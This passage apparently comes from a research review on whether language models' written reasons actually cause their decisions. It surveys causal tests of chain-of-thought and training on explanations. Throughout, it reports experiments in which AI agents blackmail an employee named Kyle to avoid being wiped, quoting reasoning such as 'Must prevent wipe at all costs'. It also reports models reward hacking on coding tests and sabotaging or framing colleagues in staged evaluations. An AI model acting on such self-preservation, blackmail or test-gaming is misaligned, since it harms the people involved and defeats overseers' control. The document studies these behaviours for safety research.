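Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers often credit language models with explaining decisions when they have shown only that the models can predict a choice or write a coherent, plausible account of it. A system could do both without explaining anything, by using correlations to guess the choice and then attaching a fluent story. Credit for explanation requires evidence that the account tracks what actually produced the choice.

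Wang writes about models that account for human decisions, but people's accounts of their own decisions are an older example of the same problem. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people may lack direct access to the processes that shape their judgments. In the choice-blindness experiments of Johansson and colleagues (2005), experimenters secretly switched the outcome of participants' choices, and participants gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. Psychologists treat what people say about their motives as data that need checking, and Wang argues that a model's account deserves the same treatment, even if models do no worse than people.

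The argument also applies to a model's account of its own choices, which is easier to test in one respect because researchers can rerun a model under altered conditions as often as they like. Wang asks anyone claiming an explanation to specify what the account is supposed to track, rule out the possibility that the system is merely rationalizing, use evidence suited to the claim, and limit the conclusion to the setting tested. The assistant's statement that it won't blackmail Kyle because the threat would coerce him already counts as a rationale. Showing that it is also an explanation would require a test in which the coercion is removed, the affair and the shutdown remain, and the assistant's decision changes.

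## Tests that remove, edit or resample the reasons

In intervention tests, researchers remove, edit or regenerate the assistant's written reasons and measure whether its choice changes. These tests can show that the decision depends on what the assistant wrote about coercion, whereas taking the coercion out of the scenario shows only whether the decision depends on the coercion itself. If the choice changes, the text had some effect. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the text may have been a post hoc justification or the edit may have missed what mattered.

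### Asking for a reason

The crudest test is to ask for reasons in some runs and not in others. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, which studied whether language models can stand in for survey respondents. They gave three open-weight models profiles of American residents, such as a Republican who rents, and asked how each resident would feel about an affordable-housing project two miles from home and one an eighth of a mile away. Each model answered 90 sets of questions in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and the explanation followed by the choice. The table shows how often answers about supporting or voting for the project differed from the choice-only answers.

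| Model | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

An explanation can't influence a choice that precedes it, so the middle column mostly shows how much the answers vary from run to run. Qwen's and Gemma's answers varied little between runs, and writing reasons first clearly changed their choices. About two-thirds of Phi-4's changes would probably have happened without the reasons. Gemma's answers became less supportive by an average of about a third of a point on a four-point scale. Phi-4's moved in both directions, so their average hardly changed.

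Requiring a rationale can therefore change what a model chooses, but the reasons in the rationale may not cause the change. Qwen's explanations mentioned distance 32 percentage points more often when they came before the answer. Cai and colleagues did not test whether those mentions affected the answers.

### Cutting the reasoning short

In a truncation test, researchers cut off a model's written reasoning partway and have it answer from what remains. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran this test on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They kept none of the reasoning, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and recorded when the answer began to match the one the model gave after its full reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three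 sets of school science questions and more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems.

Reasoning could also change answers without improving them much. On a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, it raised accuracy by only one point, yet only the algebra problems had answers that depended more on the reasoning.

*LIFT* (2025) gives a version of this test that uses probabilities. For a question q, an answer a, and reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ, the score of step i is:

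truncation score = log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the full reasoning and 0.3 after the first three steps, the fourth step scores log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. A score near zero means the answer was about as probable before that step as after the full reasoning. Because the test removes that step and everything after it, it shows when the answer became settled but not which sentence was responsible.

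Lanham and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of the eight sets. In a separate addition test, models of every size relied less on reasoning for easier sums. A model seems to depend on its written steps mainly when it can't get the answer without them, which fits what METR found with clues that were hard to decipher.

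### Replacing the reasoning with filler

Lanham and colleagues tested whether written reasoning helps a model only because the extra tokens give it more computation before it answers. When they replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, accuracy did not rise above what the model achieved with no reasoning, so the extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. They also had another model reword the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. This makes it unlikely that the benefit came from information hidden in the exact wording.

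The result for filler no longer holds for many newer models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt made models answer competition math problems immediately, with or without a string of numbers after the question. Counting from 1 to 300 raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45 to 51 percent, and dots or dummy Latin text worked about as well. The same model solved 90.6 percent with written reasoning, so filler provided only a small part of the benefit of reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found similar gains in open-weight models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, but only when the filler came between the question and the answer, presumably because a model can't work on a question it hasn't read yet.

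If a newer model still gets the right answer after researchers replace its reasons with filler, it may have done the same reasoning silently. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model needed those reasons, because the filler itself can lower accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that using Fibonacci numbers as filler slightly improved a large Qwen model's multiplication, while using the names of animals or fruits reduced its accuracy to almost zero.

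### Inserting errors

Researchers can also put a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the model follows it. In one of Lanham and colleagues' multiple-choice examples, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, it calculated 6 percent, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67 percent.

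Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this on a larger scale. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly, introduced an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of continuations on grade-school math, 22.3 percent on general knowledge, and 40.9 percent on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

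The edits to the math problems changed numbers or operations, while the other edits added false claims. Jia and Mu swapped the two kinds of edit to test whether this explained the difference. False claims in grade-school math led to wrong answers in only 6.5 percent of cases, but changed numbers in a harder arithmetic task did so in 64.5 percent. The task's difficulty for the model mattered far more than the kind of edit.

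Some studies that insert errors into a model's reasoning conclude that on easy tasks the model ignores that reasoning. But a model can also reach the right answer by reading the error and correcting it, in which case it is using its reasoning. Jia and Mu had a language model sort correct continuations into these two cases. Depending on its instructions, it classed between 4 and 89 percent of them as ignoring the error. Two human readers agreed with each other much more closely than the model agreed with itself across instructions, and they classed more of the continuations as ignoring the error than the study's main labels did.

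The problem is probably greater for models trained to reason at length, which often check their work. In Jia and Mu's study, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed inserted errors less often than the ordinary models did. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models often still reach a correct answer after researchers insert an error.

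### Text the model would not have written

Hand edits insert text that the model would probably never have written at that point in its reasoning. If the model ignores or corrects this text, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model's own reasons don't affect its behavior either. Macar and colleagues call such edits off-policy. To make an on-policy edit, which uses text the model could plausibly have written, they cut the reasoning off at a chosen point, have the model write many possible next sentences, and keep one with the meaning they want.

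The researchers compared off-policy and on-policy edits in the scenario with Kyle's affair and a similar one about whistleblowing. At influential points in the reasoning, they inserted sentences that might discourage the blackmail or whistleblowing, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical question. The off-policy sentences were written by hand or taken from the reasoning of another model or of the same model in a different context. These generally changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. On-policy sentences changed them much more, and in some cases eliminated the behavior.

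The researchers also looked at what the models wrote immediately after each insertion. These are the figures for blackmail:

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

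The models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as sentences from the other methods, but all four methods changed the immediate plan at almost the same rate. The off-policy edits had little effect on the final decisions, so the models presumably often returned to their original plan later. A test that measured only the next few lines would have missed most of the difference between the methods.

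Macar and colleagues had an AI agent construct off-policy sentences from words to which the model assigned high probability, and these still had less effect than resampled ones. Resampling may not work better in every subject. On math problems, the models ignored 32.3 percent of the resampled sentences and only 9.2 percent of the handwritten ones, perhaps because a mathematical correction makes sense in almost any context.

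### Measuring one sentence at a time

Resampling can also measure the effect of a sentence that the model wrote itself. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small Qwen models finish their reasoning 50 times from each point in it, and calculated how often they arrived at the original answer. The effect of a step, which they call its advantage, is the difference the step makes to that rate:

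advantage of step a = P(original answer | text before a, and a) − P(original answer | text before a)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark had no effect. The second led it to find a sign error and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models were poor at picking out the influential steps from the text alone, although the larger ones did better than a simple baseline.

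Steps that changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points were fairly rare, but almost every response to the hardest competition problems contained at least one. Responses to easier problems had fewer such steps.

When Du and colleagues switched on the longer reasoning mode of their smallest model, the share of responses that were likely to be correct from the first step rose from 24 to 61 percent. They conclude that these problems were effectively solved before the response began. But the model wrote out its reasoning in every rerun, so it may just have worked out the answer reliably each time. Resampling measures what a particular sentence adds to the reasoning the model would otherwise write, so it can't show what would happen if the model wrote no reasoning.

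For the same reason, an essential step can have an advantage of zero. If a problem requires squaring 12 and someone deletes the line that does so, the model may square 12 in the next line of every rerun. The answer then never changes, even though the model needed the calculation to reach it. To deal with this, Macar and colleagues added two measures, resilience and counterfactual++ importance, to the existing measure of counterfactual importance.

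Counterfactual importance compares the outcomes when a sentence Sᵢ stays in the reasoning with those when the model writes something else in its place:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here A stands for the outcomes with the original sentence and A′ for the outcomes after resampling. Tᵢ is the new sentence, and Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ means that the calculation uses only runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one. The researchers judge this with a program that represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

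D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum covers every possible outcome x, and the divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. If there are two outcomes and the probability of blackmail is near 50 percent, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 corresponds to a change of about two to four percentage points in that probability.

Counterfactual importance checks only the sentence that takes the old one's place. If the model had written "My primary goal is survival", it might write about an email instead and return to survival two sentences later. Resilience counts how persistently an idea returns:

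1. Remove the sentence and have the model continue from that point.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the one removed.
3. If it is similar enough, count one round, go to that sentence, and resample from there.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears, or after a set maximum number of rounds.

Counterfactual++ importance uses only runs in which the idea never returns:

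importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

The condition now applies to the replacement and to every sentence after it. This fixes the problem of the repeated calculation, but it also selects runs by what the model wrote later. Runs that never return to an idea may differ from the rest in other ways, and those differences may cause some of the measured effect.

### The blackmail experiment

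Macar and colleagues applied these measures to four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. The models played Alex, the AI agent that Kyle is about to wipe. For each model, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from every sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labeled each sentence by its role, such as assessing the situation, stressing urgency, identifying leverage over Kyle, forming a plan, or expressing self-preservation.

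Statements about self-preservation, such as "Must prevent wipe at all costs," were the easiest kind of sentence to remove in all four models. They disappeared for good after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Inserting more of them also had almost no effect, whether they were on-policy or off-policy.

Sentences that formed the plan mattered more. In one such sentence, the model wrote that the most direct approach was to email Kyle and make clear that his affair would be exposed. The simpler measure had given all the categories roughly similar scores, presumably because the models often restored a plan after losing one sentence of it.

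The low score for self-preservation is fairly convincing. The labeling instructions put plans that emphasized survival in the self-preservation category, and selecting runs by their later text should, if anything, have made the effect look larger. The higher score for plans is less informative because it shows where the model committed to blackmail, but not why. A run that never mentions threatening Kyle is very unlikely to end in a threat, so removing the plan comes close to removing the decision.

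The experiment also doesn't rule out a self-preservation motive. Deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves the prompt unchanged, including the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation means for the agent's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Sentences about urgency, such as one noting that the wipe is minutes away, could express the same motive without mentioning survival. The models could also have represented the motive internally without writing it down. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding that isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation. They found that these statements hardly affected the decision, so a monitor that looked for them would be checking the wrong part of the reasoning.

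We also can't infer much from this result about an assistant trained on reasons, because Macar and colleagues used the models as released and did not train them on rationales for or against blackmail. Such training might make an assistant's written reasons influence its behavior more, or only make them more fluent. To find out, researchers could collect a trained assistant's refusals, remove the idea that the threat would coerce Kyle wherever it appears, and see whether the assistant still refuses. They could then repeat the test on the same model as it was before the training.

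### Erasing a reason from the weights

Even if an idea is removed from the text and never returns, the model can still use it, because the weights are unchanged. Tutek and colleagues avoided this problem by erasing a reasoning step from the weights. They could use only questions to which the original model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, because if the answers differed, they could not assume that the model used the same reasoning in both cases.

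On those questions, deleting all the written reasoning doesn't change the answer, so researchers who only edited the text, as in a truncation test, could easily have dismissed the reasoning as post hoc. Yet erasing a single step from the weights often changed the answer. Some explanations therefore describe knowledge the model uses even when it doesn't need to write them down.

People were bad at recognizing these steps. Tutek and colleagues asked participants to rate how strongly each sentence supported the model's answer. The correlation between these ratings and the effect of erasing the sentences was only 0.15. It rose to 0.27 when the researchers excluded steps whose erasure had made the original answer more probable.

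Tests that edit the text and tests that erase knowledge are related, but a model that passes one test may fail another. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to score better on one test and then gave them the others. Training for the erasure test improved scores on the text-based tests in 24 of 30 comparisons on one set of questions and 23 of 25 on another. Among the text-based tests, however, improving a model's score on inserted errors did not reliably improve its score on paraphrased reasoning.

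Erasure also covers only knowledge that the model states, as Sun and colleagues point out. If an assistant refuses because it recognizes a test but writes only about integrity, erasing what it wrote would not reveal the real cause. Moral reasons may also be harder than facts to erase without side effects. Tutek and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions that rely on facts, partly because facts are easier to erase than arithmetic. Erasing the idea that threats are coercive could alter how a model understands the emails about Kyle as well as how it judges blackmail, which would make a changed decision difficult to interpret.

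## Value training with explanations and without them

Macar and colleagues edited the reasons of models that had received no special training in explaining themselves. Researchers who train models on explanations usually vary the explanations in the training data instead. Without editing the finished models' reasons, they compare how the models behave in situations the training didn't cover. If the behavior differs, the training data caused the difference, but it could have done so in several ways.

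### Refusals with a little reasoning and with more

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three staged tests, in which an agent can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. One training set consisted of about 10,000 transcripts of plain refusals, selected by a language model, in scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Training on it cut the average rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. The researchers also tried selecting transcripts with the model that scores replies in Claude's reinforcement learning, but this worked even less well. They think the scoring model was no better than Claude at recognizing good behavior in such situations.

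For the transcripts with more ethical reasoning, the researchers tried temporary instructions that called for honesty, deference to human decisions, openness about uncertainty, or outspoken objection to unjust rules. The 3 percent result came from an instruction that combined several of these, and using nearly three times as much data lowered the rate to about 1 percent. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

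The plain transcripts also contained reasons, so these figures compare less reasoning with more. In one, an agent that assesses damaged boats could sabotage a competing system before a test to decide which one gets the region's repairs. It declines because sabotage "would compromise my integrity and potentially create unpredictable risks." The temporary instruction also changed more than the amount of ethical reasoning in the replies. It described an agent that admits uncertainty, opposes deception and leaves the final decision to people, and a model could learn those traits from the transcripts as well as the reasons.

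### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, a user asks Claude for advice in a situation where the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The AI itself faces no temptation. One user is in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defense that might affect more than 10 percent of network capacity, and attackers have started to exploit the delay. The user asks whether to raise the threshold to 20 or 25 percent. Claude declines to name a number, because the choice depends on details of the grid that Claude doesn't know and should involve the people responsible for it. It asks what went wrong in 2019, when an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only small, easily reversed measures.

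Kutasov and colleagues generated the conversations in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. Invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem that has fairly high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
5. Generate a reply with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the reply to fit that section as closely as possible.

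The researchers then left out individual steps to see which ones mattered.

| Training data | Misbehavior in the staged tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Refusals, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice without step 4 | 2% |
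| Advice without step 6 | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of refusals, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. It also seems to have generalized better, since the model trained on advice did better overall than the models trained on refusals on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on refusals of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on.

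Most of the improvement disappeared without the final rewrite. Yet the replies from step 5 already gave advice about ethical dilemmas, were written under an instruction to follow the constitution, and presumably included reasons too. So the presence of reasons can't explain why the dataset worked. The rewrite may have supplied better reasons, but it could also have changed the advice, its tone, or how much the advice deferred to human oversight. Kutasov and colleagues don't separate these changes.

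### Explanations written for the user

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions." Claude's separate reasoning text was switched off in all of these datasets, so the reasons in question are the explanations the user reads.

The results are limited evidence about faithfulness, because the model learned to imitate explanations written for a reader, and nothing in the training checked those explanations against the process that produced its decisions. The results also don't show that training on private reasoning would have the same effect, or that the trained models' private reasoning is honest.

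The explanations also had different roles in the two kinds of data. In the printed refusals, the agent goes through its obligations before deciding what to do, so the model could learn to make its action depend on what it has just written. In the advice data, Claude takes no action, and the explanation is a large part of what the user asked for. The advice data therefore gave the model no examples of its own reasons leading to its own actions, but its behavior as an agent improved just as much.

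The model may have learned to think through ethical problems in writing and then done so in the tests. The advice-trained model that considered five options before accepting its shutdown wrote this way. But because the model could write during the tests, the results fit a direct change in its inclinations equally well.

### Two reasons for the same taste in cheese

Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the reasons in an experiment on cheese preferences. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations about cheese, but on documents about different specs. Both specs favored the same cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one gave affordability as the reason and the other gave American culture. The two models learned different values. The researchers repeated the training four times. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations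 showed the values less strongly.

This is the closest published research has come to editing the reasons at training time. The examples of behavior stay the same, but changing the reason behind them changes the model's choices elsewhere. However, a model that reads many documents about an assistant with pro-American values may become more pro-American without connecting those values to cheese. Showing that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations requires the two stages together to have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

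Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, calculated this for six models. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, the calculation is:

interaction = T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese) + T(no documents, no cheese)

This has the same form as Ikram and VanderWeele's interaction term. Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40 percent of the time with neither stage or with the cheese conversations alone, and 60 percent of the time with the documents alone. If it also reaches 60 percent with both stages, the interaction is zero, and the documents did all the work. If it reaches 75 percent, the interaction is 15 points. Baines and colleagues found the following interactions, in percentage points:

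| Base model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

Seven of the twelve figures are distinguishable from zero, one only barely, and all seven are positive. So the reason in the documents can change what a model learns from identical examples, but it doesn't do so reliably. The replication was itself limited, because Baines and colleagues trained each model only once and had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring.

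They also ran a larger version of the experiment, set in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. In one set of documents, clerks follow an egalitarian charter, and in the other they maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 assignments in which both motives favored the same crew. When the motives later conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on the charter documents followed the charter in 90 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for a model trained on unrelated text and 5 percent for one trained on the profit documents.

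When the researchers replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2 percent, with ones that favored profit over the charter, the charter model's rate fell from 90 to 13 percent. In conversation, though, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and favored rules over profit about as much as before, so asking the model about its motives would not have revealed the change.

Much of the documents' effect also came from worked examples of clerks applying the charter. In a 12-billion-parameter model, the full set of documents raised the rate at which it followed the charter from 22 to 65 percent, but documents that only described the practice raised it to 37 percent. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of example assignments. In its reasoning, the model often narrowed down the crews in the charter's terms, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then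 chose the profitable crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues applied the same method to safety. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers trained two Qwen models on documents about the spec, and then on ordinary conversations in which an assistant follows the spec. They tested the models in a different role, as email agents that discover they may be replaced and could prevent it by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger.

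| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with chains of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with chains of thought | 5% | 7% |

The figures are rates of harmful behavior. Baines and colleagues tested the released models themselves, and all six of their rates were within four points of these.

The middle row follows the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an established method of training with written reasoning, and the documents improved on it. In both models, training on documents and then on conversations without chains of thought also beat training on conversations with chains of thought. Explanations in documents can therefore improve a model's behavior without any examples of private reasoning for it to imitate. This fits training-time shaping, although the trained models might still have depended on reasons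 they wrote during the test.

Li and colleagues then varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents did better at every dataset size. After training on the documents, Qwen3-32B needed about one-tenth as many conversations with chains of thought to do equally well. With enough of these conversations, though, the model trained without the documents caught up, and both models' failure rates approached zero. A model may therefore be able to learn what the documents teach from enough examples with reasoning. But the test can't show differences between models that hardly ever fail it, and the researchers ran this comparison only once per setting.

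A study that trained a model on explicit moral theories also found transfer, but it provides less evidence about the cause. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 119 dilemmas, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. They rewarded the model for choosing the action that a given theory favors and for using words associated with that theory. On 50 new dilemmas, its score for utilitarian choices rose from 0.207 to 0.964 after utilitarian training, and its score for duty-based choices rose from 0.207 to 0.657 after duty-based training. Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement. An and Du selected the best score using the same 50 dilemmas, which inflates the results. They also didn't train a model without the vocabulary reward, so the study can't show whether rewarding the language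 of a theory helped the model apply it.

### Changing the apparent reason for bad behavior

If explanations affect what a model learns from good behavior, they should also affect what it learns from bad behavior. This is the idea behind inoculation prompting, which two papers introduced in 2025. During training, developers add an instruction to the prompt that requests or permits the unwanted behavior, and remove it afterwards. The model still learns from examples of the behavior, but the apparent reason for the behavior is now that somebody asked for it.

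Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. They gave 103 coding problems with incorrect tests to Llama 3.3 70B, which could pass the tests only by cheating, for example by making the program exit before they ran. Models that learned to cheat also became more willing to deceive people, frame a colleague or blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. In other runs, they added a line to the prompt such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." These models cheated too, but afterwards they scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny ran the training five times per condition. An earlier replication attempt by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on other models.

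Jose and Stastny next tried to teach the same excuse by training the model on about 56,000 generated documents before the coding problems. The documents presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. The training worked by every measure of belief they used. The model's answers favored reward hacking, it kept that position in debates, and it rated its own cheating more favorably. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a scale where higher is worse, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without documents or an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

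Documents could still create a new association. After Jose and Stastny trained the model on documents linking reward hacking to consequentialist ethics and then taught it to cheat, it gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. They conclude that documents can attach a new meaning to a behavior but don't easily override one the model learned in pretraining. If they are right, the cheese experiment was an easy case, since few models have strong prior associations with a preference for cream cheese, and blackmail is probably a harder one.

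Inoculation also depends on features of the prompt that have little to do with reasons. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models to write insecure code. Prompts that mentioned "malice" prevented nearly all of the wider misalignment, while prompts that mentioned being "evil" were somewhat less effective. The inoculated models could still misbehave when the prompt said "You write secure code", even though that gives them no reason to misbehave. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that drew out the unwanted behavior more strongly before training tended to suppress it better after training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

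These findings suggest a simpler account, in which a prompt that already makes the behavior likely leaves training less to change in the weights, and what training does change stays tied to the prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) supports the second part. In that study, an invented word marked the training situation, and prompts containing the word often brought back the bad behavior even when they negated it, though the strength of the effect varied widely between runs. A model that had understood the word as a reason should have responded differently to the negation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to bring the behavior back if it puts the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity in internal state predicted the behavior better than similarity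 in wording or meaning did, although the evidence is only correlational.

### Other explanations for the gains

The models trained on explanations behaved better, at least in the tests by Kutasov and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. But this doesn't show that they act on the reasons in those explanations, since something else in the training may have improved their behavior.

The ethical reasons may have helped by giving the models better replies to imitate. An agent that thinks carefully about its obligations may also notice more of the facts, find a legitimate way to raise its complaint, and state more clearly what it won't do. The experiment without the final rewrite fits this explanation well, because its lower-quality advice had hardly any effect. Using the same number of transcripts doesn't rule this explanation out, since the transcripts can still differ in quality. A fair control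 would use replies that are equally long, careful and well written but contain no ethical reasons, and Kutasov and colleagues don't report one.

Explanations also carry cues about character. Claude Sonnet 4's behavior changed with the name of the AI in a story, which suggests that its conduct depends partly on what kind of character it takes itself to be playing. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fictional stories in which an AI sets healthy boundaries, handles criticism calmly and treats people well. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none specifically targeted blackmail, but adding them to documents about the constitution reduced blackmail and other misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories described the characters' reasons, but the researchers say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

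The content of such documents may matter less than their topic. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well and another on 230,000 about AIs that choose badly, with explanations of why each AI rejected the alternative. Both models then learned to reason about mathematics and code. Afterwards, they scored about the same on most tests of conversation. On tests of agents, neither differed significantly on average from a model trained without such documents. The model trained on good choices did better on blackmail, but the one trained on bad choices did better on a test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent to the models.

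A model might instead learn what its developer expects and comply, whatever reasons the developer gave. Documents about a constitution reveal much about the expected behavior. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled more facts about Claude's constitution also did better in the blackmail test. They take this as a sign that the models had partly internalized the constitution, but the same result would be expected if the models were acting on their knowledge of the rules. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so training had apparently taught them more about Claude's values than they claimed as their own.

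Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran the best control for this explanation in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They wrote three constitutions for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the same five rules, including honesty and avoiding harm. The first gave no reasons. The second told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from American interests, arguing for example that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. After training, the models with the second and third constitutions explained their choices with the reasons they had been taught, but all three models scored similarly on most tests of misalignment, honesty and ability. On a test of agents like the ones above, the model with the American reasons misbehaved about as often as the original model, and the other two misbehaved somewhat more often.

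Here, training changed the reasons the models gave much more than it changed their behavior. But Khursheed and colleagues trained only one small model, and only once per constitution, so they could have missed a modest effect. American interests are an odd reason to avoid harm, and a better reason might have changed behavior more. Li and colleagues found that specs worked better when they explained the values behind their rules, though adding detailed subrules helped too.

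The result of the cheese experiment is harder to attribute to better writing, because both models trained on identical conversations. Knowledge of the cheese rules doesn't explain the result either, since both specs contained the same rules. The experiment is good evidence that the content of an explanation can shape a model, at least when the explanation introduces a new association. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution survived reinforcement learning on safety tasks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that the advantage from its documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

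### The missing tests

Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report a test in which they removed or edited the reasons their trained models wrote. Li and colleagues did train models on examples with and without chains of thought, but a model trained without them may still write reasons when it acts. We therefore don't know whether the large drops in misbehavior would persist if the models had to act without writing reasons, or if their reasons were replaced with different ones.

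A control during training would also help. Researchers could train one assistant to refuse to blackmail Kyle on the grounds that the threat would coerce him, and another on the same refusals with equally long and polished explanations that give a poor reason, such as the chance that the email would bounce. If both assistants behaved equally well in new situations, the ethical content of the explanations would hardly matter, but it would matter a great deal if the second assistant resorted to blackmail once it had a reliable way to deliver the threat.

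Researchers could use the two cheese models to test whether the reasons a model writes before a choice affect that choice. Suppose the affordability model has to choose between a cheap foreign car and an expensive American one, and starts by writing about the price. Researchers could replace that passage with one in which the other model praises American manufacturing, then let the affordability model finish. If it now chose the American car, the new passage would be influencing its choice. If it still chose the cheap one, the documents would have given it a preference that no longer depends on the reasons it writes.

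## Rationales placed after the answer

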